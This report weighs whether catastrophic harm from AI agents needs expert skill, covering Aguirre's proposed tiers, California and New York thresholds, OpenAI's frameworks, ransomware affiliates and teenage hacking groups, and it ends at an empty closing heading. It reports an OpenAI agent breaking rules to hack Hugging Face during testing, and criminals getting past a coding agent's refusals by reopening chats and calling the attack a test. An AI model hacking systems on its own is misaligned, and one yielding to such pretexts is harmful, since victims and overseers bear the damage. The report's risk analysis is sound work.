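# Whether catastrophic harm from AI agents requires expert-level skill

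## What counts as catastrophic harm, skill, scale and persistence

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It consists of a trained model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a work loop. One model can run as many copies at once, each called an instance. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work, but the same agents can write fraudulent messages or search computer networks for weaknesses.

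Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which AI agents need the strictest rules. One proposal reserves those rules for systems that are autonomous, general and as capable as human experts, and puts general autonomous agents of ordinary competence under lighter ones. This approach is safe only if causing very large harm requires expert-level skill, the ability to do a task as well as a trained specialist, even when something goes wrong. People without such skill have caused great harm by hiring specialists, trying again after failure, working in large numbers, or using something dangerous they already had access to. AI agents may be able to copy some of these methods but not others.

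### Aguirre's three properties

The proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination, at a high level, of autonomy (acting without direction from others), generality (coping with many kinds of task, including new ones) and intelligence (doing mental work well). He considers the risks most acute when all three are combined. The essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, concludes that such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

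An appendix to the essay defines the terms. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense, and counts OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 as intelligent. The class in dispute therefore lies below o3's level, among smaller and cheaper models, which are also the easiest to run in large numbers.

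Aguirre sorts systems into five tiers. A general, autonomous system of less than expert intelligence is strong in two of the three properties he considers and falls in the tier he labels RT-2. Its developer would have to register with a national authority before training. Before release, national authorities would also have to approve independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. For a system strong in all three properties (RT-3), the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. The safety case would then have to guarantee the limit on risk and cover controllability, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Neither tier is banned as such, since the scheme's only outright ban applies to models above fixed amounts of computing power.

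His liability rules come closer to that summary. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is "weak", roughly "below human expert level at the tasks for which it is intended". Aguirre's example is a capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant. The test does not depend on the number of copies, so ten thousand copies of that assistant would qualify as easily as one. Aguirre still expects systems with two strong properties to need major efforts to manage, and he warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others.

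### The thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of the relevant state laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025. According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

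In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is "more than one billion dollars" of damage to property or loss of it. Either must arise from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, sets out:

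- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Expertise appears only in the item on weapons. For cyberattacks and theft, the legislators' test is whether the agent acted without human oversight, so an unskilled agent can qualify if it does enough damage.

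New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has almost the same definition as California's law. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that amended the act, also requires "more than fifty people" or "more than one billion dollars", and "a single incident". The definitions are similar because Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor compromised after she reportedly threatened to veto the original unless she could replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

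The words "single incident" matter a great deal for agents that cause many small harms. If criminals used one model to steal $1,500 from each of a million people, they would take $1.5 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but each theft would be an incident of $1,500. Worldwide fraud losses add up this way to far more than a billion dollars a year. A lawyer might argue that one coordinated campaign is one incident, and New York's definitions don't include the word. California's drafting history weakens that argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the July draft, which covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, legislators had cut the number of victims from 100 to 50 and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct".

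The narrower wording has some merit, since investigators can trace one event to one model more easily than they can trace a million scattered thefts, and prosecutors can already charge thieves under ordinary criminal law. But under that wording, a developer can assess "catastrophic risk" exactly as the statute requires and never consider losses that build up slowly.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for itself in its *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 15, 2025), which governs when its models need special safeguards. The framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria, and two of them bear on harm that accumulates. The danger must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, by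 that kind of actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". Mass fraud by agents could well be net new, because agents might make it far cheaper, but it would probably fail the second of these criteria, because banks and police can respond while losses are still mounting.

Volume does count in the framework's cybersecurity category. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. These rules may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

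OpenAI has a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the thresholds in the state laws, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When it published this framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An attack that cost $2 billion would therefore be catastrophic under the Frontier Governance Framework but far short of severe under the Preparedness Framework.

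By the lower of these thresholds, harm is catastrophic when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or when more than $1 billion of property is damaged or lost. Harm can reach that threshold in a single event or cumulatively, when many smaller incidents are added together, but the plain wording of both state laws excludes cumulative harm.

### Whose skill, and whose decision

The skill in an attack can come from the human in charge (operator skill) or from the AI agent (agent skill). OpenAI uses this distinction in its biological thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to a novice, which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. One way for a model to be "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The right-hand column below follows those two thresholds, and the examples on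 the left are hypothetical.

| | Agent below expert level | Expert-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice operator** | A petty fraudster runs a thousand instances that send scam messages and answer the replies | A person with basic laboratory training gets enough help to make a known biological weapon |
| **Expert operator** | A professional intruder leaves routine network scanning to agents and does the difficult break-ins himself | A trained virologist uses an agent to develop a dangerous new pathogen |

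A novice using an expert-level agent is a different case from a thousand mediocre agents. The agent gives the novice expert skill, which a capability ceiling (a rule that no system may exceed a stated level of skill) would take away. The ceiling would not affect the thousand mediocre agents, because they have no expert skill. Only a limit on their number, or a defence that defeats all of them, would help. News reports often blur the two cases, because "amateur uses AI to break into company" is a good headline whether the agent used expert skill to find a way in or tried stolen passwords until one worked.

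Agent skill is also harder to measure than the table suggests, because it depends on the harness as well as the model. Aguirre notes that software that lets several instances check one another's work can greatly improve the result. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what it may do in real use.

The discussion so far has assumed a human who wants the harm, but agents can also act on their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names both "misuse and misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers and users do not want. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Humans had assigned the agent a goal, and it broke the rules while pursuing it. When an agent acts like this, no skilled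 operator takes over at the difficult moment, so the attack can go only as far as the agent's own skill and access allow. Misuse can go further because a criminal can make up for a weak agent with their own knowledge or someone else's.

The difference also matters legally. SB 53's clause on theft covers only conduct with no meaningful human oversight, so it does not apply to a gang that closely directs the agents it uses to steal.

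OpenAI's documents allow for agents that are autonomous but not expert, and place them at the bottom of the scale. The lowest of the three loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework describes a model that reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but does not approach expert human performance on them. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. In the Preparedness Framework, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction is only a research category. The listed response, a report on safeguards against misalignment, applies to models that already have High or Critical capability in a tracked field. As in Aguirre's scheme, autonomy leads to the stronger response only when the model is also highly capable.

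### Expected harm

A simple product allows a comparison between a few skilled attempts and many clumsy ones:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Scale is the number of attempts or workers running at the same time, and persistence is continuing or trying again after failure, over hours or months. Both increase the total number of attempts. Throughput is the number of attempts completed per unit of time across all instances. Skill mainly raises the chance of success, and often the harm per success too, since a specialist can go after richer targets.

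An agent can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. In a hypothetical case, an expert-level agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in half of them, costing its victims $2 million each time, for a total of $1 billion. A weak agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts against the same targets has a success rate a hundred times lower, so it needs a hundred times as many attempts, or 100,000, to do the same damage.

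That calculation gives cumulative harm. The risk of single-event harm depends on whether one success could cross the threshold by itself, since no number of $2 million thefts makes one theft of $1 billion. It also depends on how likely it is that at least one attempt succeeds. With N attempts, each with chance p, that likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 attempts give 95%.

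These figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another. Instances of the same model may well violate this assumption, because they share the same weaknesses and can all fail at the same obstacle. In the extreme case of such correlated failure, a thousand copies amount to a single attempt, and the chance of any success stays at one in a thousand. The long-run average number of successes does not change, because when one copy succeeds they all do, but an attacker who needs only one success gains nothing from the other 999. Defenders can also violate the assumption by repairing the flaw or blocking the account after the first few attempts, which lowers both the chance that later attempts succeed and the average.

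The other assumption is that the attack has no bottleneck, meaning a required step that an agent cannot complete by making more attempts. The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each step, given the steps before it. Ten steps at 90% each give a 35% chance overall, and an agent can make up for that by trying again. But if the agent has no chance of completing one of the steps, its overall chance is zero however many times it tries. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI lists access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics among the physical barriers, and an agent cannot get enriched uranium by repeatedly querying a model.

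## How ransomware affiliates hire the skill they lack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the criminals offer to sell. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which gives even victims with good backups a reason to pay. Writing ransomware takes specialist knowledge, but its developers often rent it to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. In return, the developers take a share of each ransom. This business is called ransomware-as-a-service.

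### From developer to launderer

An attack involves several kinds of work, and one person sometimes does more than one of them. The developer writes the encryption program and runs the services around it. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a database that a hacker leaked from LockBit, whose ransomware was the most widely used in the world in 2022. LockBit's control panel stored the ransomware built for each victim and affiliates' chats negotiating payment. At The Gentlemen, a gang that emerged in mid-2025, an administrator known as zeta88 maintains the ransomware and the panel. He also hands out kits for disabling security software, according to *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (Check Point Research, 2026), an analysis of the gang's leaked chats.

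An access broker finds a way into a company's network, such as a working password, and sells it instead of using it. The Gentlemen buy some of their access from brokers. They get the rest by guessing passwords in bulk and by exploiting known flaws in firewalls and in VPN appliances, the devices that let staff log in from outside.

The affiliate uses that access to obtain administrator rights, spread to other machines, switch off security software, copy the data and start the encryption. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), an academic study of the ransomware economy, explains that in many gangs the affiliate also negotiates with the victim and collects the payment. Affiliates may move freely between gangs for a better commission or better software.

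Negotiation is fairly routine. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 of LockBit's chats with victims and found the same stages recurring. In The Gentlemen's chats, zeta88 drafted a letter for use against any company, listing the fines and reputational damage it risks by refusing to pay. In one negotiation, the gang opened at $250,000 and settled for about $190,000. Victims often hire professional negotiators of their own.

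Ransoms arrive in cryptocurrency, and criminals can also hire launderers to turn it into money they can spend. The Gentlemen used chains of exchanges and private buyers, and one member described a man who brought cash at the end of the month. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency of all kinds in 2025, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

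The affiliate usually keeps most of the ransom. The Gentlemen offer affiliates 90%, and several people who worked on the same victim often split it. Shares are not always fixed. The security firm CloudSEK (2026) traced payments to a newer gang, Aurora, and found that the smaller share ranged from 21% to 46%. Its sources said the parties negotiated the affiliate's cut for each victim.

These shares suggest that skill at breaking in is scarce. A developer can rent the same program to a hundred affiliates at little extra cost, while each break-in takes new work. If anyone could do that work, affiliates would compete for it and their share would presumably fall. Some of the 90% may also be payment for the risk of arrest.

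### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline supplies roughly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to Fortune (2021). Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told senators that the attackers got in with a single stolen password. It opened an old VPN that didn't ask for a second proof of identity, Kelly and Resnick-Ault (2021) reported. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant told a House hearing that the company had thought the account was inactive. The employee whose account it was may have used the same password on another website that hackers had breached, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused*.

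On May 7, 2021, an employee found the ransom note. Colonial itself then shut down the whole pipeline because it feared the software might give the attackers physical control, according to a committee document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). The pipeline stayed offline for five days. Petrol prices jumped, drivers panic-bought fuel and some areas ran short.

Colonial paid $4.4 million in bitcoin through hired intermediaries on May 8. American officials later recovered 85% of the bitcoin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that this was exactly the share that Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, believed the affiliate had received. The other 15% would have gone to DarkSide, the gang that supplied the ransomware.

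Taking over a pipeline's control equipment requires expert skill, but the affiliate never had to do it. He disabled the company's computer systems, and the company stopped the fuel as a precaution. The harm was large because of the victim he reached. Even so, the ransom was less than 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws, and panic buying and higher prices probably don't count as damage to property.

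### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used to reach their desktops remotely, and that didn't ask for a second proof of identity. They then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways", copied data and released ransomware nine days after breaking in, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the UnitedHealth chief executive's statement to a House subcommittee. Witty said this attack succeeded even though his company repelled more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year.

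Witty attributed the attack to BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, a gang that rented its ransomware to affiliates. In his statement, he did not distinguish the affiliate's work from the gang's. Under the usual division of labor, the affiliate would have broken in and moved through the network, and BlackCat would have supplied the ransomware.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, according to Dark Reading's *UnitedHealth Congressional Testimony Reveals Rampant Security Fails*, but the disruption was far larger. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in early payments and interest-free loans. That figure measures how much money had stopped moving, but it overstates the loss because providers must repay the loans. Bloomberg Government covered the data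 theft in *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) called the attack the most consequential in the history of US health care.

In both cases, the attackers got in with a stolen password that any competent criminal could have used. The later steps took more skill, and Change Healthcare's attackers spent more than a week inside the network unnoticed.

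### How skilled the affiliates are

Many accounts describe affiliates as having little skill. *Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence by Network Forensic Analysis* (2026), for example, says that the rental model lets them extort victims with "relative ease and minimal technical expertise".

LockBit's leaked database, which covers December 2024 to April 2025, seems to support this. It lists 75 users, and the gang had labelled 62 of them "newbie" and only five "verified". Some had passwords as weak as "Lockbit123". But police had already disrupted LockBit by then, and the gang was recruiting through an entry-level programme that cost $777. The database is therefore good evidence of who signed up, but weaker evidence of which affiliates did the damage.

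Police records give a better idea of how such recruits fare. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation against LockBit, identified 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Up to 114 of the 194 had paid thousands to join but never received a ransom. Renting expert-made software did not make most of them successful extortionists, but it may still have made them harmful, since an attack that earns nothing can destroy files and close a business for weeks.

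Some affiliates, by contrast, are seasoned professionals. Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, whom American prosecutors have indicted, was a member of the Russian crime group Evil Corp. Investigators told Computer Weekly that he built LockBit attacks against at least 60 victims and tried to extort $100 million. Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young hackers, has also worked as an affiliate. The HIPAA Journal reports that after the police operation, LockBit's active affiliates fell to 69, and those who remained carried out cruder, less harmful attacks. It concludes that many of the abler affiliates had left. Their departure would have mattered much less if the software supplied all the skill.

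The Gentlemen's chats show how people of uneven ability work together. Check Point Research counted about 332 published victims in the first five months of 2026 and credited them to a core of about nine people. The administrator chooses targets and assigns them to teams of two or three. One member, quant, wrote his own program for collecting passwords. Another, qbit, scans for weak devices and often asks the others for manuals and working tools to disable security software. One message refers to "rookies" on one of the gang's chat servers.

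The typical successful affiliate therefore seems to be a competent technician. He can find his way around a company's network with other people's tools, but he may not be able to write ransomware. He needs more skill than a beginner but less than an expert.

### Payments and attacks in 2025

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments made in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its 2024 total similarly rose from $813 million to $892 million. The highest annual total was more than $1 billion, in 2023.

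Attacks have grown much faster than payments. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to about 28%, the lowest on record. That share was 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The median payment rose more than fourfold, to nearly $60,000. Gangs inflate their claims, and LockBit filled its relaunched site with victims of other gangs' ransomware, but the trend suggests that more attacks no longer bring in more money overall.

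An organisation that refuses to pay a ransom still has to rebuild its systems, so total damage may have grown while ransom payments stayed flat. Ransom totals also exclude nearly all of the disruption at Change Healthcare.

### Which links AI agents could take over

In August 2026, Gambit Security and CloudSEK published reports on Aurora, a gang whose hackers had left a server open to the internet. The server held records of 28 conversations, dated April 8 to May 21, with Cursor, a coding agent that SpaceX now owns. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model well below the company's best. Satter (2026) reviewed part of the data for the Reuters article *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* and identified victims including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a title insurance company in Louisiana.

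The hackers gave the agent login details or an existing route into each network. It then scanned for other machines, set up VPN connections, checked what rights a user had and tried known attacks on the systems that control passwords. The hackers sometimes named the tool to use and sometimes gave only a goal. Most commands failed at first, and some never worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026). The agent refused a handful of times, and the hackers then started a new conversation and again claimed that the attack was only a test.

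Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. This is an expert's guess, since nobody timed the same attacks without the agent, and Reuters could not establish how much it contributed to the break-ins. If the upper figure is right, an affiliate could attack three companies in the time two used to take.

The case is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers. CloudSEK found that the affiliate behind the server had compromised more than 20 organisations and gained deep access to 17 of them. Most of the attack code was public and unchanged, but he had written some of his own and rebuilt one toolkit for attacking firewalls. He was a practised operator using a mediocre agent to save time. The case doesn't show that the agent could have attacked a company alone, or that a novice could have done so with its help.

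Other steps in an attack look easier to automate. Testing stolen passwords is repetitive, and buying access requires only money and a seller. Negotiation suits a language model because much of it follows a script. Laundering is harder because it depends on exchange accounts, buyers who trust the seller and sometimes a person carrying cash. But an agent's operator could hire launderers, as gangs do now.

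Agents can already help the developer too. Researchers have built a laboratory prototype of ransomware that relies on a language model, and zeta88 says he built The Gentlemen's administration panel in three days with AI assistance, though he added that the user still has to understand and correct the code. The gang has also discussed having a model sort through stolen data, but the member who suggested it admitted he had no idea how.

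An agent could run rented ransomware, as a human affiliate does, and so benefit from expert skill it doesn't have. A capability ceiling that measured only the agent's own skill would miss this. The main question is therefore whether agents below expert level could do the affiliate's work inside the victim's network without a practised human to correct them. If they could, a shortage of competent affiliates would no longer limit the business, and one developer's program could be used in far more attacks than it is today.

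Renting ransomware also exposes affiliates to police action against the developer. Agencies from 12 countries seized the infrastructure that all LockBit affiliates shared. Castaño and colleagues report that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the raid, although the gang later resumed its attacks. Agents that rented from one developer would be vulnerable to the same kind of raid. They could avoid this by writing and maintaining their own ransomware, but that would take much more of the developer's skill.

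## How teenage and amateur hackers breached large organisations

Several groups of teenagers and young adults have broken into large organisations with less help than ransomware affiliates, who pay specialists for the parts of an attack they can't do themselves. The groups bought stolen passwords or talked employees into letting them in, and tried again when an attempt failed.

### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was an extortion group that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in late 2021 and 2022. It had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and several were under 18. The fullest account is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private-sector security experts. The Board studied several overlapping groups together and didn't try to determine which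 group carried out which attack.

These hackers often began with a working login bought from an access broker. If the company also required a second proof of identity, the hackers sent the login's owner repeated approval requests, sometimes late at night, until the owner approved one. They also phoned help desks posing as staff, and paid insiders. Lapsus$ offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week to move customers' numbers to SIM cards the group controlled, so that it would receive the customers' login codes.

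Little of this was technically new. The hackers sometimes got in through flaws that software makers had already fixed, but researchers never saw them use a "zero-day", a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. Other people had made most of their tools. Once inside, they searched for passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets and chat messages. The Board concluded that the trade in stolen logins allows "low-skill attacks" on well-defended organisations for a few thousand dollars.

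The groups stole source code from technology and games companies. Lapsus$ also attacked Brazil's health ministry in December 2021 and disabled the systems that issued digital vaccination certificates. By one account the Board cites, the hackers deleted the country's entire database of COVID-19 vaccinations. The FBI found no evidence that any victim paid Lapsus$ a ransom, although other experts told the Board that some had.

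### Scattered Spider

Scattered Spider, named by a security company, has mostly English-speaking members and has also worked as a ransomware affiliate. British prosecutors consider it more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026). Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026) describes how members often phone a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password. The security firm Flashpoint, quoted in The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years, $13M Restitution* (2025), has observed that they tend to choose one industry and attack as many of its companies as they can in a short time.

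Tyler Buchanan, from Dundee, took part in an early campaign between 2021 and 2023. He and his associates sent employees hundreds of text messages warning that their accounts were about to close, with links to fake login pages. According to Head Topics' *Tyler Buchanan Jailed for Cyber Heist Linked to Scattered Spider Attacks*, he admitted stealing almost £9 million in cryptocurrency from at least a dozen American companies.

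In September 2023, the network breached MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company, and disabled room keys, slot machines and payment systems, according to ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM*. It also breached a rival, Caesars Entertainment, and allegedly stole customer data. Press reports also tie the network to attacks in spring and summer 2025 on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Those attacks left shelves empty for weeks, and Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders.

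The best-documented case is the attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. Thalha Jubair, then 18, and Owen Flowers, then 17, were inside its systems from August 31 to September 3, 2024. They worked up to 16 hours a day, Jubair from his parents' flat and Flowers from his grandmother's home. The attack put 148 systems out of action, and all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person, according to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The attack and recovery cost TfL £29 million, and it claims another £10 million in lost income, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (2026). The total, about $52 million, is roughly a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

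A court had already convicted Jubair in 2023 of hacking and blackmailing the chipmaker Nvidia as a member of Lapsus$. Krebs on Security reported that American prosecutors have since linked him and another member of Scattered Spider to $115 million in ransoms. That case was still open in July 2026.

### PowerSchool and Mirai

Matthew Lane was a student at Assumption University in Massachusetts. Between August and December 2024 he used stolen login details to enter the network of a company that stores school records, according to the US Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). The extortionists threatened to publish the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless the company paid about $2.85 million.

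The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison* identifies the company as PowerSchool and puts its costs at more than $14 million. PowerSchool paid the ransom, and Lane later forfeited about $161,000, SC Media reported. PowerSchool's costs were therefore almost 90 times what Lane forfeited.

In 2016, three young men, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai, software that took over poorly secured cameras, routers and video recorders. Their attacks relied on the number of devices they controlled, which reached hundreds of thousands at Mirai's peak. They could order all of them to flood a website with traffic until it failed. Jha, a student at Rutgers University, had already attacked the university's network repeatedly, taking its coursework portal offline for days at a time.

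Mirai's creators had real technical skill. They wrote the program themselves and looked for undisclosed flaws in the devices, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. But they had to do this work only once. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that they rented out parts of the network to other criminals. In autumn 2016 Jha posted the program's source code on a criminal forum, and other criminals have used versions of it ever since.

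### Why persistence worked

A call to a help desk takes a few minutes. If each call has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a login reset, 20 calls give a 64% chance of at least one reset and 45 calls give 90%, even if the caller never improves. Different people answer at different hours, so these attempts are closer to independent than repeated attacks on one piece of software, which fail in the same way each time. Help desks also hear all day from real employees who have forgotten their passwords, so a failed call may not look suspicious.

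The TfL attack followed this pattern. Jubair and Flowers had partial login details from criminal marketplaces but still needed someone to reset the second proof of identity. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a senior NCA officer said the reset took several attempts and called the pair persistent.

These hackers could also survive failures that would ruin other attackers. A spy agency may want to stay inside a network for years, so a clumsy call that alerts the target can end the whole operation. Lapsus$ wanted attention as well as money, and it announced its attacks on Telegram, a messaging service, where it polled its tens of thousands of followers on whom to attack next. When one company held out, the group could move on to another.

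Persistence replaced the skill of finding a technical way in, but it worked only where someone could be persuaded to cooperate. Physical security keys remove much of that opportunity, because an employee can't read a key out over the phone or approve a fake login with it by mistake. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that such hardware resisted these groups best. Lapsus$ once tried to take over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff and failed because the accounts had extra protection. But attackers can still get around the keys if a help desk will register a new device for a convincing caller who claims to have lost one.

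### Does "low-skill" fit?

Prosecutors called the TfL hackers "highly skilled with computers". Flowers's own lawyers called him "an immature child trying to show off", according to Westminster Extra's *Jail for 'Oliver Twist' hacker*. The judge's view is more useful, since both sides had an interest in the sentence. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), he called the attack a "sophisticated intrusion" and treated the pair's expertise as a reason for a heavier sentence, because it meant they probably understood the consequences.

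Their histories support him. Jubair had taken part in a major hack before TfL, and prosecutors traced Lane's attacks back to 2021. A researcher told the Board about a Lapsus$ member who had posted about breaking into networks at 11 or 12. Many of these hackers were amateurs, with no training or employer, but they weren't beginners.

The attacks also took more technical knowledge after the first login. By one security firm's estimate, 40% to 60% of Lapsus$'s intrusions involved exploiting flaws in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can do what on a company network. The flaws were well known, but using them takes practice. Some related groups could disable security software. In January 2022, hackers took over a support contractor's computer to reach a service provider's internal tools and, through them, the provider's customers. Planning an attack in these three stages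 requires a good understanding of how companies work together.

These hackers relied mostly on social skills to get in. A caller has to speak fluent English, sound like a hurried employee, know what a help desk will ask and stay calm when the person on the line hesitates. Standard tests of hacking ability measure only how well someone can find and exploit flaws in software, so a person could fail one and still get into a large company.

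Only hackers who get in or get caught attract attention. Head Topics estimates that Scattered Spider has about a thousand people, and nobody knows how many of them tried the same methods and failed. More than half of LockBit's affiliates may never have received a ransom. The successful attacks therefore show what a persistent, socially confident person can do, but not how often an average attacker succeeds.

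### Where the groups stopped

The physical effects were small. Casino guests were locked out of their rooms and London lost a booking service for disabled passengers, but the trains kept running, partly because TfL quickly stopped the attack by shutting down its own computer network. Prosecutors said the pair "could have shut down TfL completely", and the Crown Prosecution Service reported chats suggesting that they would "nuke access". The NCA estimates that a shutdown of the transport network could have cost the British economy up to £56 billion (about $75 billion), mostly in lost business rather than damage to property. Since the shutdown never happened, the estimate is better evidence of how much one could cost than of whether two teenagers could cause it.

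Flowers moved on to two American hospital groups within days. He threatened to lock their systems and admitted in a chat that this "might kill some 90-year-old on life support", according to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026). Police arrested him during the attack.

The hackers were also bad at hiding. Jubair streamed the TfL attack live, and police found recordings of it on Flowers's laptop. Members of the groups the Board studied reused the same servers against several victims, which made their attacks easier to connect. At least one group boasted in public while it was still copying a company's data, and the company stopped it. Judges have since sentenced several of the hackers.

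| Hacker | Age at sentencing | Case | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paras Jha, Josiah White, Dalton Norman | 21 to 22 | Mirai | September 2018: five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 restitution each | Krebs on Security |
| Noah Urban | 20 | Cryptocurrency thefts with Scattered Spider | August 2025: ten years and $13 million restitution | The Hacker News |
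| Matthew Lane | 20 | PowerSchool and a telecoms company | October 2025: four years and $14.1 million restitution | US Department of Justice |
| Thalha Jubair, Owen Flowers | 20 and 18 | TfL; Flowers also for the hospital groups | July 2026: five and a half years each | National Crime Agency |
| Tyler Buchanan | 24 | Text-message campaign and cryptocurrency thefts | 2026: six years | Head Topics |

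The Mirai sentences were light because the three men had helped the FBI with other cases. The arrests appear to have worked, at least for a while. Lapsus$ went quiet after September 2022, and the NCA says that arresting Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted" Scattered Spider. But the security firm Group-IB describes the network as many small groups that share tools but often work independently, so it may carry on, according to Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*, a Swedish news report. Flowers kept trying to hack from prison.

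### Which of these limits an AI agent shares

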